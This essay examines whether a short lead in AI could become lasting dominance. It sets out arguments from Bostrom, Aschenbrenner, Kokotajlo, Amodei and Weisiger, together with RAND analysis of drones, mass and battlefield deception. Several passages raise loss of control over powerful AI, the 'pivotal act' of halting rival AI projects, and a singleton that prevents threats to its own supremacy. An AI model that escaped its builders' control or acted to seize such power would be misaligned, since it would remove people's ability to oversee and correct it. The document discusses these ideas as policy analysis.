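# Can a Temporary Lead in AI Be Turned into Lasting Dominance?

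## What a lead is and what it takes to turn one into dominance

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time between when one actor, usually a state or a company, reaches a given AI capability and when its nearest rival does. Writers on AI policy and international security disagree about whether an actor could use such a lead to gain a position that rivals can no longer contest. Most of them have the United States and China in mind.

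In 1965, as Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be better than people at designing more intelligent machines, and that the cycle could leave humans far behind. This is called an intelligence explosion, a term that now covers any rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether such an explosion might put one project far enough ahead to dominate the world. The question reached American policy debate about ten years later. Mateusz, writing at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, attributes this mainly to two 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The US-China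 Economic and Security Review Commission then recommended that Congress fund a race to advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### Capability, lead and gap

An AI capability is something an AI system can do to a stated standard, such as finding flaws in software or finishing a week's programming work without help. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence, which lies beyond AGI, as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

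The capability gap, which is the difference in what two actors' AI can do at the same moment, matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that superintelligence has no discrete threshold, so a country that reached it a week before its rival would not automatically be supreme.

The capability gap produced by a lead of a given number of months depends on how fast capability is growing. Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that the follower moves along the leader's path L months behind. The leader's AI is then more capable by a factor of 2^(L/d). A four-month lead gives a factor of 2 if the doubling time is four months, and a factor of 16 if it is one month.

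| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 months | 1.6 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The column for a four-month doubling time is close to one measured pace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Amadori and colleagues cited a doubling time of seven months for this measure, which would make a four-month lead equal to a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. A one-month doubling time is a hypothetical pace that an intelligence explosion might bring. Doubling the score on METR's measure also doesn't mean twice the power. A model that can handle programming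 tasks twice as long may be no better at finding submarines, and nobody knows how to convert gains in one into gains in the other.

The gap in capability can also widen while the lead in time stays the same. Suppose both actors double their capability every four months until AI takes over most of the research, and every month after that. If the leader is four months ahead, its AI is twice as capable as the follower's when it reaches that point. Over the next four months the leader doubles four times and the follower once, which makes the leader's AI 16 times as capable. After that both double monthly, so the ratio stays at 16 and the lead at four months. According to Amadori and colleagues, some experts expect the gap to keep growing ever faster. That would require either that the doubling time keeps falling as capability rises or that something, such as a shortage of computing power, keeps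 the follower from moving as fast as the leader did.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats AI progress as a series of capability levels and argues that a single step up need not give a decisive advantage over the level below. How long a lead an actor needs then depends on how fast capability grows. If each level is one doubling and the leader has to be three levels ahead, it needs a year's lead when capability doubles every four months, but only three months' lead when capability doubles monthly. In the faster case, though, the leader also has only three months before the follower reaches the level from which the leader started. That may be ample time for an attack by software, but it is very little for anything that requires new factories, unless AI speeds up construction as well as research.

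### Decisive strategic advantage and lasting dominance

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority in technology and other respects so great that the project with it could achieve "complete world domination". He distinguishes having this advantage from choosing to use it.

*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says that domination may require far more than the ability to threaten destruction. It adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Mateusz makes a similar point about recent wars, noting that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted.

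Later writers have adjusted the definition, and the adjustments change what counts as success:

- Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, build in duration. The holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and can sustain that position indefinitely.
- Pimpale builds in will. The actor must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues with its own. A weapon that would kill nearly everyone might meet this test for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. An enforceable treaty could meet it without any fighting, and the advantage would then belong to the treaty's leading states together.
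- Delaney separates success from its price. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing against any adversary, yet it might still lose cities in the process. Delaney reserves "overwhelming strategic advantage" for the case in which the cost to the winner is negligible too.

Bostrom's wording is the most widely used and leaves duration open. Lasting dominance is more demanding because it requires a position that rivals can no longer contest, even with time to recover and improve their own AI. An actor could have enough power to win a war next month and still not have lasting dominance.

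### Preemption and preventive attack

In debates about AI, preemption can mean that the leader disables or outgrows a rival before the rival can respond. Preemption in this broad sense does not require force, since fast enough economic growth might have the same effect.

Strategic studies use "preempt" more narrowly. A state preempts when it strikes first because an enemy attack is under way or seems imminent. The textbook case is Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt, whose forces were massing in the Sinai. A state attacks preventively when no enemy attack is imminent, but it expects the balance of power to move against it and chooses to fight before that happens. Pimpale recalls that several American hawks, some of them senior officers, argued for preventive war in the early Cold War, while the Soviet Union still lacked the means to retaliate in kind. President Eisenhower balked at the likely death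 toll, and the idea never went further than a strategy exercise.

Writing about AI sometimes blurs the distinction between pre-emptive and preventive attacks. Delaney and Mateusz both use "pre-emptive" for an attack by a follower to keep the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. In strategic studies, that attack is preventive, and Hendrycks and colleagues do call it "preventive sabotage". A leader could also have a preventive motive if it expected its rival to catch up.

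### The chain of conversion

Conversion is the series of steps by which a lead in AI capability becomes power over rivals that lasts. Six conditions have to hold.

1. The lead lasts long enough to use. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals and through economies and armed forces, works against this. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence brought only gradual improvement, other states could build their own and keep rough parity.

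2. AI capability becomes usable economic, cyber or military means. Among the possibilities that Amadori and colleagues collect are missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, massed autonomous drones and an explosion in industrial output. The economic route leads through a decisive economic advantage, an early lead in growth that feeds on itself until the follower cannot restore the balance in time. Pimpale lists obstacles on the military side: a new weapon may require slow physical experiments, may fit badly into existing forces and may fail in the field.

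3. These means neutralise the rival. If the rival has nuclear weapons, they must also deal with its second-strike capability, the forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Patell and Guest state the requirement as a threshold: the leader has to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level.

4. The leader is confident enough to act. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use from those that work only as long as they stay secret. An actor can threaten with the open kind and perhaps never have to strike. It cannot threaten with a secret cyberweapon without giving the victim a chance to close the hole, so it has to decide on an attack without the evidence that a public demonstration would provide.

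5. Rivals do not stop it first. Their counteraction can take the form of imitation, defence, dispersal, alliance, sabotage or attack. Belief matters here as much as fact: Patell and Guest warn that adversaries might take extreme preventive action against a decisive advantage that is not technically possible at all.

6. The result holds. The leader must keep defeated or outgrown rivals from recovering, and must stay in one piece itself. Amadori and colleagues note that a state which won an AI race might not remain stable at home.

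The six conditions are not independent. If they were, and each had a 90% chance of being met, all six would be met only 53% of the time. But a very large capability gap would make it easier to build the means, neutralise the rival and hold the result, so someone who expects such a gap can consistently expect it to lead to most of the conditions being met.

Delaney observes that very fast progress might catch the rival off guard, while progress that is too slow might never produce a decisive advantage; at speeds in between, over months to years, the rival probably has time to notice and respond. A leader therefore wants its AI to improve quickly enough to open a gap and, if possible, without alarming the rival, but it may not manage both.

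### The two main views

On one view, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, a short lead could be enough for dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months" could decide the outcome. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another. Much of this view depends on AI acting faster than human institutions can notice, decide and respond.

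The other view is that turning a lead into dominance is slow and likely to fail. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring real military advantages, but ones that are uncertain, easy to overstate and open to countermeasures. He expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the core interests of the states that have them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes what it calls the "Durable Lead Assumption", the premise that early advantages in AI development turn into a lasting geopolitical edge. The closest category in the survey by Amadori and colleagues is the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work but does not enable any one actor to prevail over all the others. This second view is compatible with expecting very capable AI. Weisiger, a political scientist, takes no position on whether AGI is near, but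 supposes that someone has built it and asks what the first country to have it could do.

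## The case that a short lead can become permanent

Besides the dominance and replacement doctrines, the survey by Amadori and colleagues describes an extinction doctrine, in which AI becomes as powerful as the dominance doctrine expects, and about as quickly, but people lose control of it and no state or company wins. Someone who holds the dominance doctrine therefore expects superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful and its builders to stay in charge of it. Amadori and colleagues add that the boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp and that many experts hedge between them.

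### The argument in premises

The argument for dominance is scattered over several essays and books. Put together in its holders' order, it has four premises:

1. Automated research widens a small lead. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress no longer has to wait for human researchers, and the first actor to reach that point pulls away.
2. The wider gap yields new weapons, cyber power or economic growth that rivals' existing defences cannot withstand.
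3. The leader acts before its rivals adapt.
4. The leader then uses its advantage to keep rivals down, above all by stopping their AI programmes, so that they never catch up.

If all four hold and the leader keeps control of its own AI, a lead of a few months at the start of automated research could make the leader permanently dominant.

### Why one project would pull ahead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether a short lead becomes permanent depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins, because competitors in a technological race are seldom that close together. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and ideas will have time to spread among them. At speeds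 in between, either could happen. Bostrom also notes that members of large human organisations have their own aims and may leak secrets or quarrel. He expects an AI system to avoid this weakness, because its parts need not have separate aims.

Bostrom was writing before large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Pimpale recalls that many of Bostrom's contemporaries expected something closer to an old chess engine, built by explicit programming, which could have improved itself quickly because it needed no lengthy training. Extrapolating from language models, which do need lengthy training, Pimpale expects a takeoff of months to years at best, with several projects under way at once and none far ahead. Pimpale therefore concludes that a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than in Bostrom's fast-takeoff scenario.

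Aschenbrenner's case works even if takeoff lasts months rather than days. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Research also needs chips and electricity, which could slow this progress. Amadori and colleagues report that proponents of the doctrine think AI may loosen these limits too, by speeding up the design and production of better chips. They also cite a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. There is little sign of such a lasting lead between the United States and China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes China as having steadily narrowed the gap despite American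 restrictions.

There is more support for the idea that automated research has begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This supports the first half of premise 1 but not the second, because Amodei sees the same thing starting across the industry, and if all the leading companies speed up together, none gains time on the others.

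### From a wider gap to dominance

Pimpale thinks the first dangerous weapons a very capable AI develops will more likely be ones people already foresee, and would have developed anyway within 20 to 50 years, because these are easier to reach than weapons nobody has thought of, which the AI could in principle also invent. He points out that H. G. Wells described an atomic bomb in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before anyone built one. If he is right, premise 2 claims in effect that the leader would fight with weapons from a few decades in the future. Amadori and colleagues list candidates that include biological weapons, cyberattacks able to disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy.

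Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear deterrents rests largely on missile defence, which he expects to improve dramatically with better sensors and targeting. If there were also an industrial explosion, robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of a rival's missiles. The leader could then destroy the rival's military power without taking significant casualties, which would meet Delaney's standard of an overwhelming advantage.

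A lead of months may be too short to build missile defences, though. Aschenbrenner speaks of months when he describes the difference between two AI systems, but of "a matter of years" before superintelligence leaves older armed forces hopelessly outclassed. Interceptors and the factories that make them would take years. A follower six months behind in AI would have superhuman systems of its own well before then, unless the leader had widened its lead or stopped the follower earlier. A cyberattack could come sooner because it needs no new factories, so the claim that months are enough depends more on software than on missile defence.

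On premise 3, Pimpale argues that an actor willing to use a decisive advantage would have a strong incentive to take the first workable route to one. Waiting for a better route would give competitors time to catch up, and another opportunity might not come.

Aschenbrenner would prefer the leader to bargain. Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and the United States would share its peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He hopes this would avoid a standoff or a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. The offer works only if the other side believes that it has lost and that the winner will keep the promise. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept even an agreement to slow AI down if it leaves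 China permanently in second place.

If bargaining failed, the leader could stop other AI programmes by threat or attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, coined the term "pivotal act" for using a controllable AI to halt all competing projects. The result could be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Premise 4 is easier to defend than it may look, because rivals that cannot develop AI are unlikely to catch up. The hard part is gaining the ability to stop them, and then keeping watch for as long as anyone might try again.

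### Whether gradual progress is enough

Before Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that the conclusion does not require a sudden jump. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Under that forecast, Kokotajlo still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

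He started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he wrote that modern aircraft in a dogfight with aircraft thirty years older would be limited only by their ammunition. He borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about nine times in ten, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. By that reasoning, a thirty-year lead would have been enough for world conquest at several points since the Industrial Revolution, but no great power ever got that far ahead of the others. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is only 0.3 to 3 years, and leads of that length are common in technology.

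Kokotajlo also argued that the leader's technology would not leak to rivals fast enough to erase its lead. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he said a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project. He added that spying depends on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

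One reader objected to the 1939 analogy, arguing that an army sent back to 1910 would leave behind the trade and industry that supplied it. Europe in 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so the tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used its industry, or reorganised its own economy within a year or two. The reader doubted that German stockpiles would have lasted that long. He also cited a real case with a gap of about thirty years, the failed American war in Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from the war that ended in 1989.

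The objection about supplies applies to AI more than Kokotajlo allowed at the time. A company might have software the equivalent of thirty years ahead but still buy its chips, machines and electricity from the present-day economy. Christiano similarly argued that a project that keeps its inventions to itself gives up revenue it could spend on computing power, and falls behind projects that sell theirs. His doubts were about companies; he accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

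Kokotajlo promised an improved version. While working on his reply, he found that the original argument "made a big mistake", and he added a note to the post referring readers to a review where he explains it. He had confused the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks with the leader's lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

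Some invented numbers illustrate the mistake. Let one unit be a year's progress at the old pace. By the historical analogy, a decisive advantage then takes 30 units. A project that is three years ahead before the speed-up has a lead of 3 units. Unless it adds to its stock of secret advances in the meantime, it still leads by 3 units when progress becomes ten times faster, which now puts it less than four months ahead. The mistake is to assume that it is still three years ahead, which at the new pace would be 30 units and look decisive.

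Whether the leader's stock of exclusive ideas grows depends on where progress comes from. If every project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the stock grows as leader and follower accelerate, but the lead stays at three years. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the follower shares equally in most of the acceleration. In the invented numbers, 9 of each year's 10 units are then public and the leader adds 1 of its own. After three years the leader has 6 units that the follower lacks, and if the follower gains only the 9 public units a year, the leader is about eight months ahead. At that rate, the stock would take 27 years to reach 30 units. The calculation ignores the leader's advantage in Kokotajlo's model, where a project with more ideas also finds new ones faster.

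Kokotajlo still believed that a thirty-year lead had been enough and that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. But he dropped the step in his argument where the leader keeps its lead for years while the rest of the world also accelerates. He now thought that, to the extent that many projects share in the progress, there is a strong automatic force against anyone gaining a decisive advantage. But he thought a single corporation could probably still gain one if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

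Premise 1 needs the same step. Automated research widens a lead, measured in time, only if the leader's own systems produce much of the progress and the results stay secret. At present, Chinese developers appear to benefit a good deal from following American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them about 6 to 7 months behind, but 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. A leader could try to prevent this by publishing less and keeping its best models for its own use, but Christiano's objection about lost revenue would then apply unless a government paid.

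### What the argument cannot do without

The argument does not depend on everything its holders believe. The date of AGI affects when the race is decided but not whether a lead can be decisive, and the logic is the same whether the leader is the United States or China. The gap only has to become very wide once and stay wide until the leader has acted; it does not have to grow without limit. Premise 2 offers several routes, so even if missile defence will fail, cyberattack might still work. But at least one route has to work, and against a nuclear power it has to deal with retaliation.

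The argument needs premise 3, because a rival that adapts in time turns a decisive advantage back into an ordinary one. It also needs premise 4 if the result is to be permanent. The American nuclear monopoly, for example, ended after four years because nobody stopped the Soviet programme.

The assumption about control is just as necessary and easier to overlook. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside manufacturing, alliances and every other source of national strength. The more powerful the AI has to be for premise 2 to hold, the more the argument depends on the leader's ability to control it. A defender of the dominance doctrine can answer that control is a technical problem which the leader will have solved, and that a larger lead leaves more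 time to solve it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) still rate the risk of losing control as high, along with the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime, for a plan in which the US government races to advanced AI and then establishes control over AI development worldwide. They base this plan on Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's writing. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to dangerous AI development. They also list turning an advantage in AI into a decisive advantage over other actors as a separate challenge, so the plan could fail at this point even if the United States kept its lead.

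### Amodei's more cautious claim

Amodei has written about leads since 2024, usually with more hedging than Aschenbrenner. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he hoped that a coalition of democracies might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, defended American limits on chip sales to China after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to matching American models in some respects. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important*, Amodei argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most advanced models, "at least temporarily". He thought it unclear whether this would last, but saw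 at least a possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones.

Amodei presents premise 1 as a possibility and says little about how the advantage would become power over China. He also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the export controls he recommends, although that does not make his argument wrong.

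By January 2026 Amodei was describing China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, keeps the concern about China but changes what the lead is for. Amodei now wants companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, and writes that self-improvement by AI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the same essay warns that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and says that global pacing will require China's cooperation. NDTV reports that he wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". He therefore asks the US government not to sell China advanced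 chips, and to act against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission.

Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges the size of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. The larger the lead, the more time they can give to safety without being overtaken. This is hard to reconcile with the strong argument for dominance, because if a lead of a few months could decide everything, giving up even one month would be a grave risk. President Trump, who says that "whoever wins AI wins", has drawn a similar conclusion and opposes slowing down.

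Amodei has since published a second part of the essay, which proposes principles for legislation. They include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would improve themselves without needing people (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Such a limit would hold back the process by which, in premise 1, a temporary lead becomes durable.

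The Chinese government and state media gave little weight to the distinction between a safety margin and a bid for dominance. KPBS reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Amodei of fearmongering, and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector".

### Stronger and weaker versions

People who say that a lead could become permanent may have quite different outcomes in mind:

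| Version | What the leader must achieve | What it needs from the argument |
|---|---|---|
| World domination | Its decisions prevail everywhere, including over nuclear powers | All four premises, and control of its own AI |
| Control over rivals' AI | Rivals govern themselves but cannot build AI as strong as the leader's | The same, though a treaty could take the place of force |
| Lasting economic primacy | Rivals cannot match its output or growth | A gap that feeds on itself through growth, and rivals who do not interfere |
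| A longer lead | Rivals stay a year or two behind | A continuing advantage in chips, talent or secrecy |

Control over rivals' AI is a more ambitious goal than it looks. Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as little more than this, reasoning that an actor with such control would eventually dominate the world. Aschenbrenner's deal would leave China in charge of its own affairs, but Chinese leaders would have to trust an ever stronger United States to keep honouring it. They might resist the deal almost as hard as they would resist conquest.

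Economic primacy differs more from domination, because a country could have by far the largest economy in the world and still be unable to disarm a smaller nuclear power or make it close its AI laboratories. A country seeking economic primacy would also have less need for a surprise attack, because slow, visible growth might never give its rival a clear occasion to fight.

Much policy writing on AI competition is about the longer lead in the last row. In a 2026 paper that sets out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic writes of the United States and its allies locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and says the task now is largely to avoid squandering an existing advantage in computing power. Export controls might well secure such a lead, but it would last only as long as the controls worked, and China would still have its nuclear weapons and its own AI programme.

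## The case that military advantage is slow to build and easy to counter

Even a country with a secure AI lead of a year or two must put that lead to use in its armed forces before it can defeat anyone. Weisiger argues that much of the advantage would be lost in the process. AGI would certainly make decisions faster than human commanders, and it might make better ones. He treats quality and speed separately because different things limit them.

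### Better decisions against an unpredictable enemy

Opponents in a war learn to be unpredictable. One way is to choose between moves at random, with set odds, which is called a mixed strategy in game theory. Suppose an attacker can advance in the north or the south, and the defender has enough reserves to cover only one. An attack succeeds 80% of the time against the uncovered side and 20% of the time against the covered one. If the defender tosses a coin to decide where to send the reserves, the attacker wins half the time wherever it goes, and being more intelligent won't help it guess where they are. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time and would suffer losses even when it won. He also expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that enemies would look for.

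But the coin flip only stops the attacker from predicting where the reserves will go. An attacker with better sensors might see where they went. One with better weapons might win 95% of the time against the weak sector and 70% against the strong one, which averages 82.5% when a coin flip decides where the reserves go. Unpredictability is therefore a good defence against an AI whose only advantage is brilliant strategy, but a weaker one against an AI that has also designed better sensors and weapons.

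Weisiger's main example of one great power outwitting another is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the French and British about where its main attack would come, and they sent large forces into the Low Countries while German tanks came through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and turned those forces around, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger argues that an AGI might find the best gamble available but would still be gambling.

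The example also shows how much a gamble can win, since France asked for an armistice less than six weeks after Germany attacked. A year later Germany gambled again by invading the Soviet Union, and it lost the war. A leader seeking lasting dominance over several great powers would probably have to win more than one such gamble, and a single failure against a nuclear-armed rival could be catastrophic.

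There may be no clever way to defeat a well-prepared defence. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so armies spread out, hide, combine different kinds of units and trade ground for time. Weisiger accepts that an AGI able to simulate very complex battles could in principle find the way through with the fewest losses, but he thinks those losses would still be heavy. Defenders can use AI too, and in the longer term he expects well-supplied positions that use it well to become even harder to take.

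### New weapons and their counters

Speed might achieve what cleverness cannot. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a Senate committee that AGI might give a large first-mover advantage through the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Weisiger considers several weapons of this kind, including drone swarms that fight at superhuman speed and surveillance that makes the whole battlefield visible. He accepts that they might remove the conditions that now make attacks on good defences so difficult. But he expects the enemy to respond, as both armies have in Ukraine. There the cycle has gone roughly like this:

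1. A new weapon gives one side an edge. Small, cheap drones let soldiers find and hit targets from a safe distance. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, visited Ukraine in 2024. Most of the drones there were remotely piloted, according to Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, and so depended completely on the link to their operators.
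2. The other side attacks the weak point. Jammers cut the radio link, and nets stop some of the drones that get through. Weisiger notes that the defences include such low-tech measures as well as sophisticated ones.
3. The attacker changes the weapon so that the defence no longer works. A drone can trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming doesn't affect, or it can carry software that steers it without an operator.
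4. The defender looks for the new weak point. Fibres snag and break, and a disguise may fool the software. China's army is already training for this. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe troops learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's systems.

Drones have remained important in Ukraine throughout, so the counters have limited their effect without cancelling it.

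Weisiger adds that a weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other side. Major armies have so much firepower that no system would survive long, so the side with AGI would have to replace its equipment constantly. If it had 10,000 drones at the front and lost a tenth of them each day, it would need 1,000 new ones a day to stay at that strength, however fast its AI made decisions. Its factories and supply lines would then limit how large a force it could keep at the front.

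One weakness of the comparison with Ukraine is that Russia and Ukraine are near-equals in this technology and adapt at human speed. The attacker's advantage depends on how quickly the defender finds a counter compared with how often the attacker produces something new. If the attacker introduces a new weapon every six months and the defender needs three months to counter it, the attacker has an uncountered weapon half the time. If AI lets the attacker introduce a new weapon every month while the defender still needs three, the defender faces three uncountered weapons at any moment. If the defender's own AI then cuts its response to two weeks, the attacker is back to having an edge half the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the gap in AI capability matters so much. Counter-innovation protects a follower whose AI is good enough to keep pace, but it may not protect one that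 has fallen far behind.

Weisiger grants part of this, since he expects the gap to grow between armed forces that have absorbed AI and those that have not. He takes the Iraq War as proof that a military unprepared for modern battle should not fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. But he expects AGI to give a smaller advantage over an advanced military that uses AI short of AGI, because much of the benefit of speed arrives before AGI does. The disagreement is then about whether a follower some months behind would be more like Ukraine facing Russia or Iraq facing the United States. If superintelligence follows AGI within months, as Aschenbrenner expects, the follower could go from Ukraine's position to Iraq's within a year.

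Recent experience suggests that cheaper technology is narrowing some military gaps. Scharre (2026) calls the conflict with Iran America's "first taste of a new era of warfare", in which affordable drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups do more damage than their size would suggest. He contrasts this with earlier eras, when the United States held major leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons. But this technology has already spread, so the conflict is weaker evidence about a leader that keeps its best systems to itself and uses them before anyone can copy them.

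### Numbers, hiding and command

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a preliminary RAND assessment, examines whether AI would favour the side with the better technology. It divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It recommends that the US military look for uses of AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

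Mass, meaning numbers, can defeat better weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the study, describes 300 autonomous fighters facing 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone, but the drones win according to Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. In this model, each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of enemy aircraft and their lethality, so a force's strength is its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, and about 300 of them survive.

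The 9-to-1 ratio is roughly the advantage that Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. According to the RAND paper, this is probably about as large an advantage in quality as anyone can get against a sophisticated rival. A threefold advantage in numbers is enough to offset it. AI can make those numbers affordable, because an uncrewed aircraft doesn't need a cockpit, life support or years of pilot training. ScienceBlog cites an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

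This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that every aircraft can fire at every enemy, which the square law requires. If the drones could reach the fighters only a few at a time, strength would depend on numbers rather than their square, and the fighters would win easily, by 2,700 to 950. The second is that there is a ceiling on quality. Offsetting a lethality ratio of 100 would take ten times the numbers, and Kokotajlo's comparison of aircraft thirty years apart suggests a ratio limited only by how much ammunition the better aircraft carries. A leader with automated factories could also have the numbers as well as the quality. The case for mass is strong against a modest lead in AI, especially when the follower has more factories, but it depends on the ceiling on quality, which believers in a decisive advantage dispute.

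The study also predicts that forces will still be able to hide. AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than any analyst, but it can also run what the authors call "fog of war machines". These would direct swarms of decoys, time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead, generate fake radio traffic and show the enemy some real forces to add to the confusion. Amadori and colleagues list these machines as a possible source of dominance, but in the RAND analysis they also help the weaker side, because it may only need to keep its forces alive.

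One reason ScienceBlog gives is that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems. The other, more persuasive reason is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, and a side that hides well can withhold that information or obscure it with decoys.

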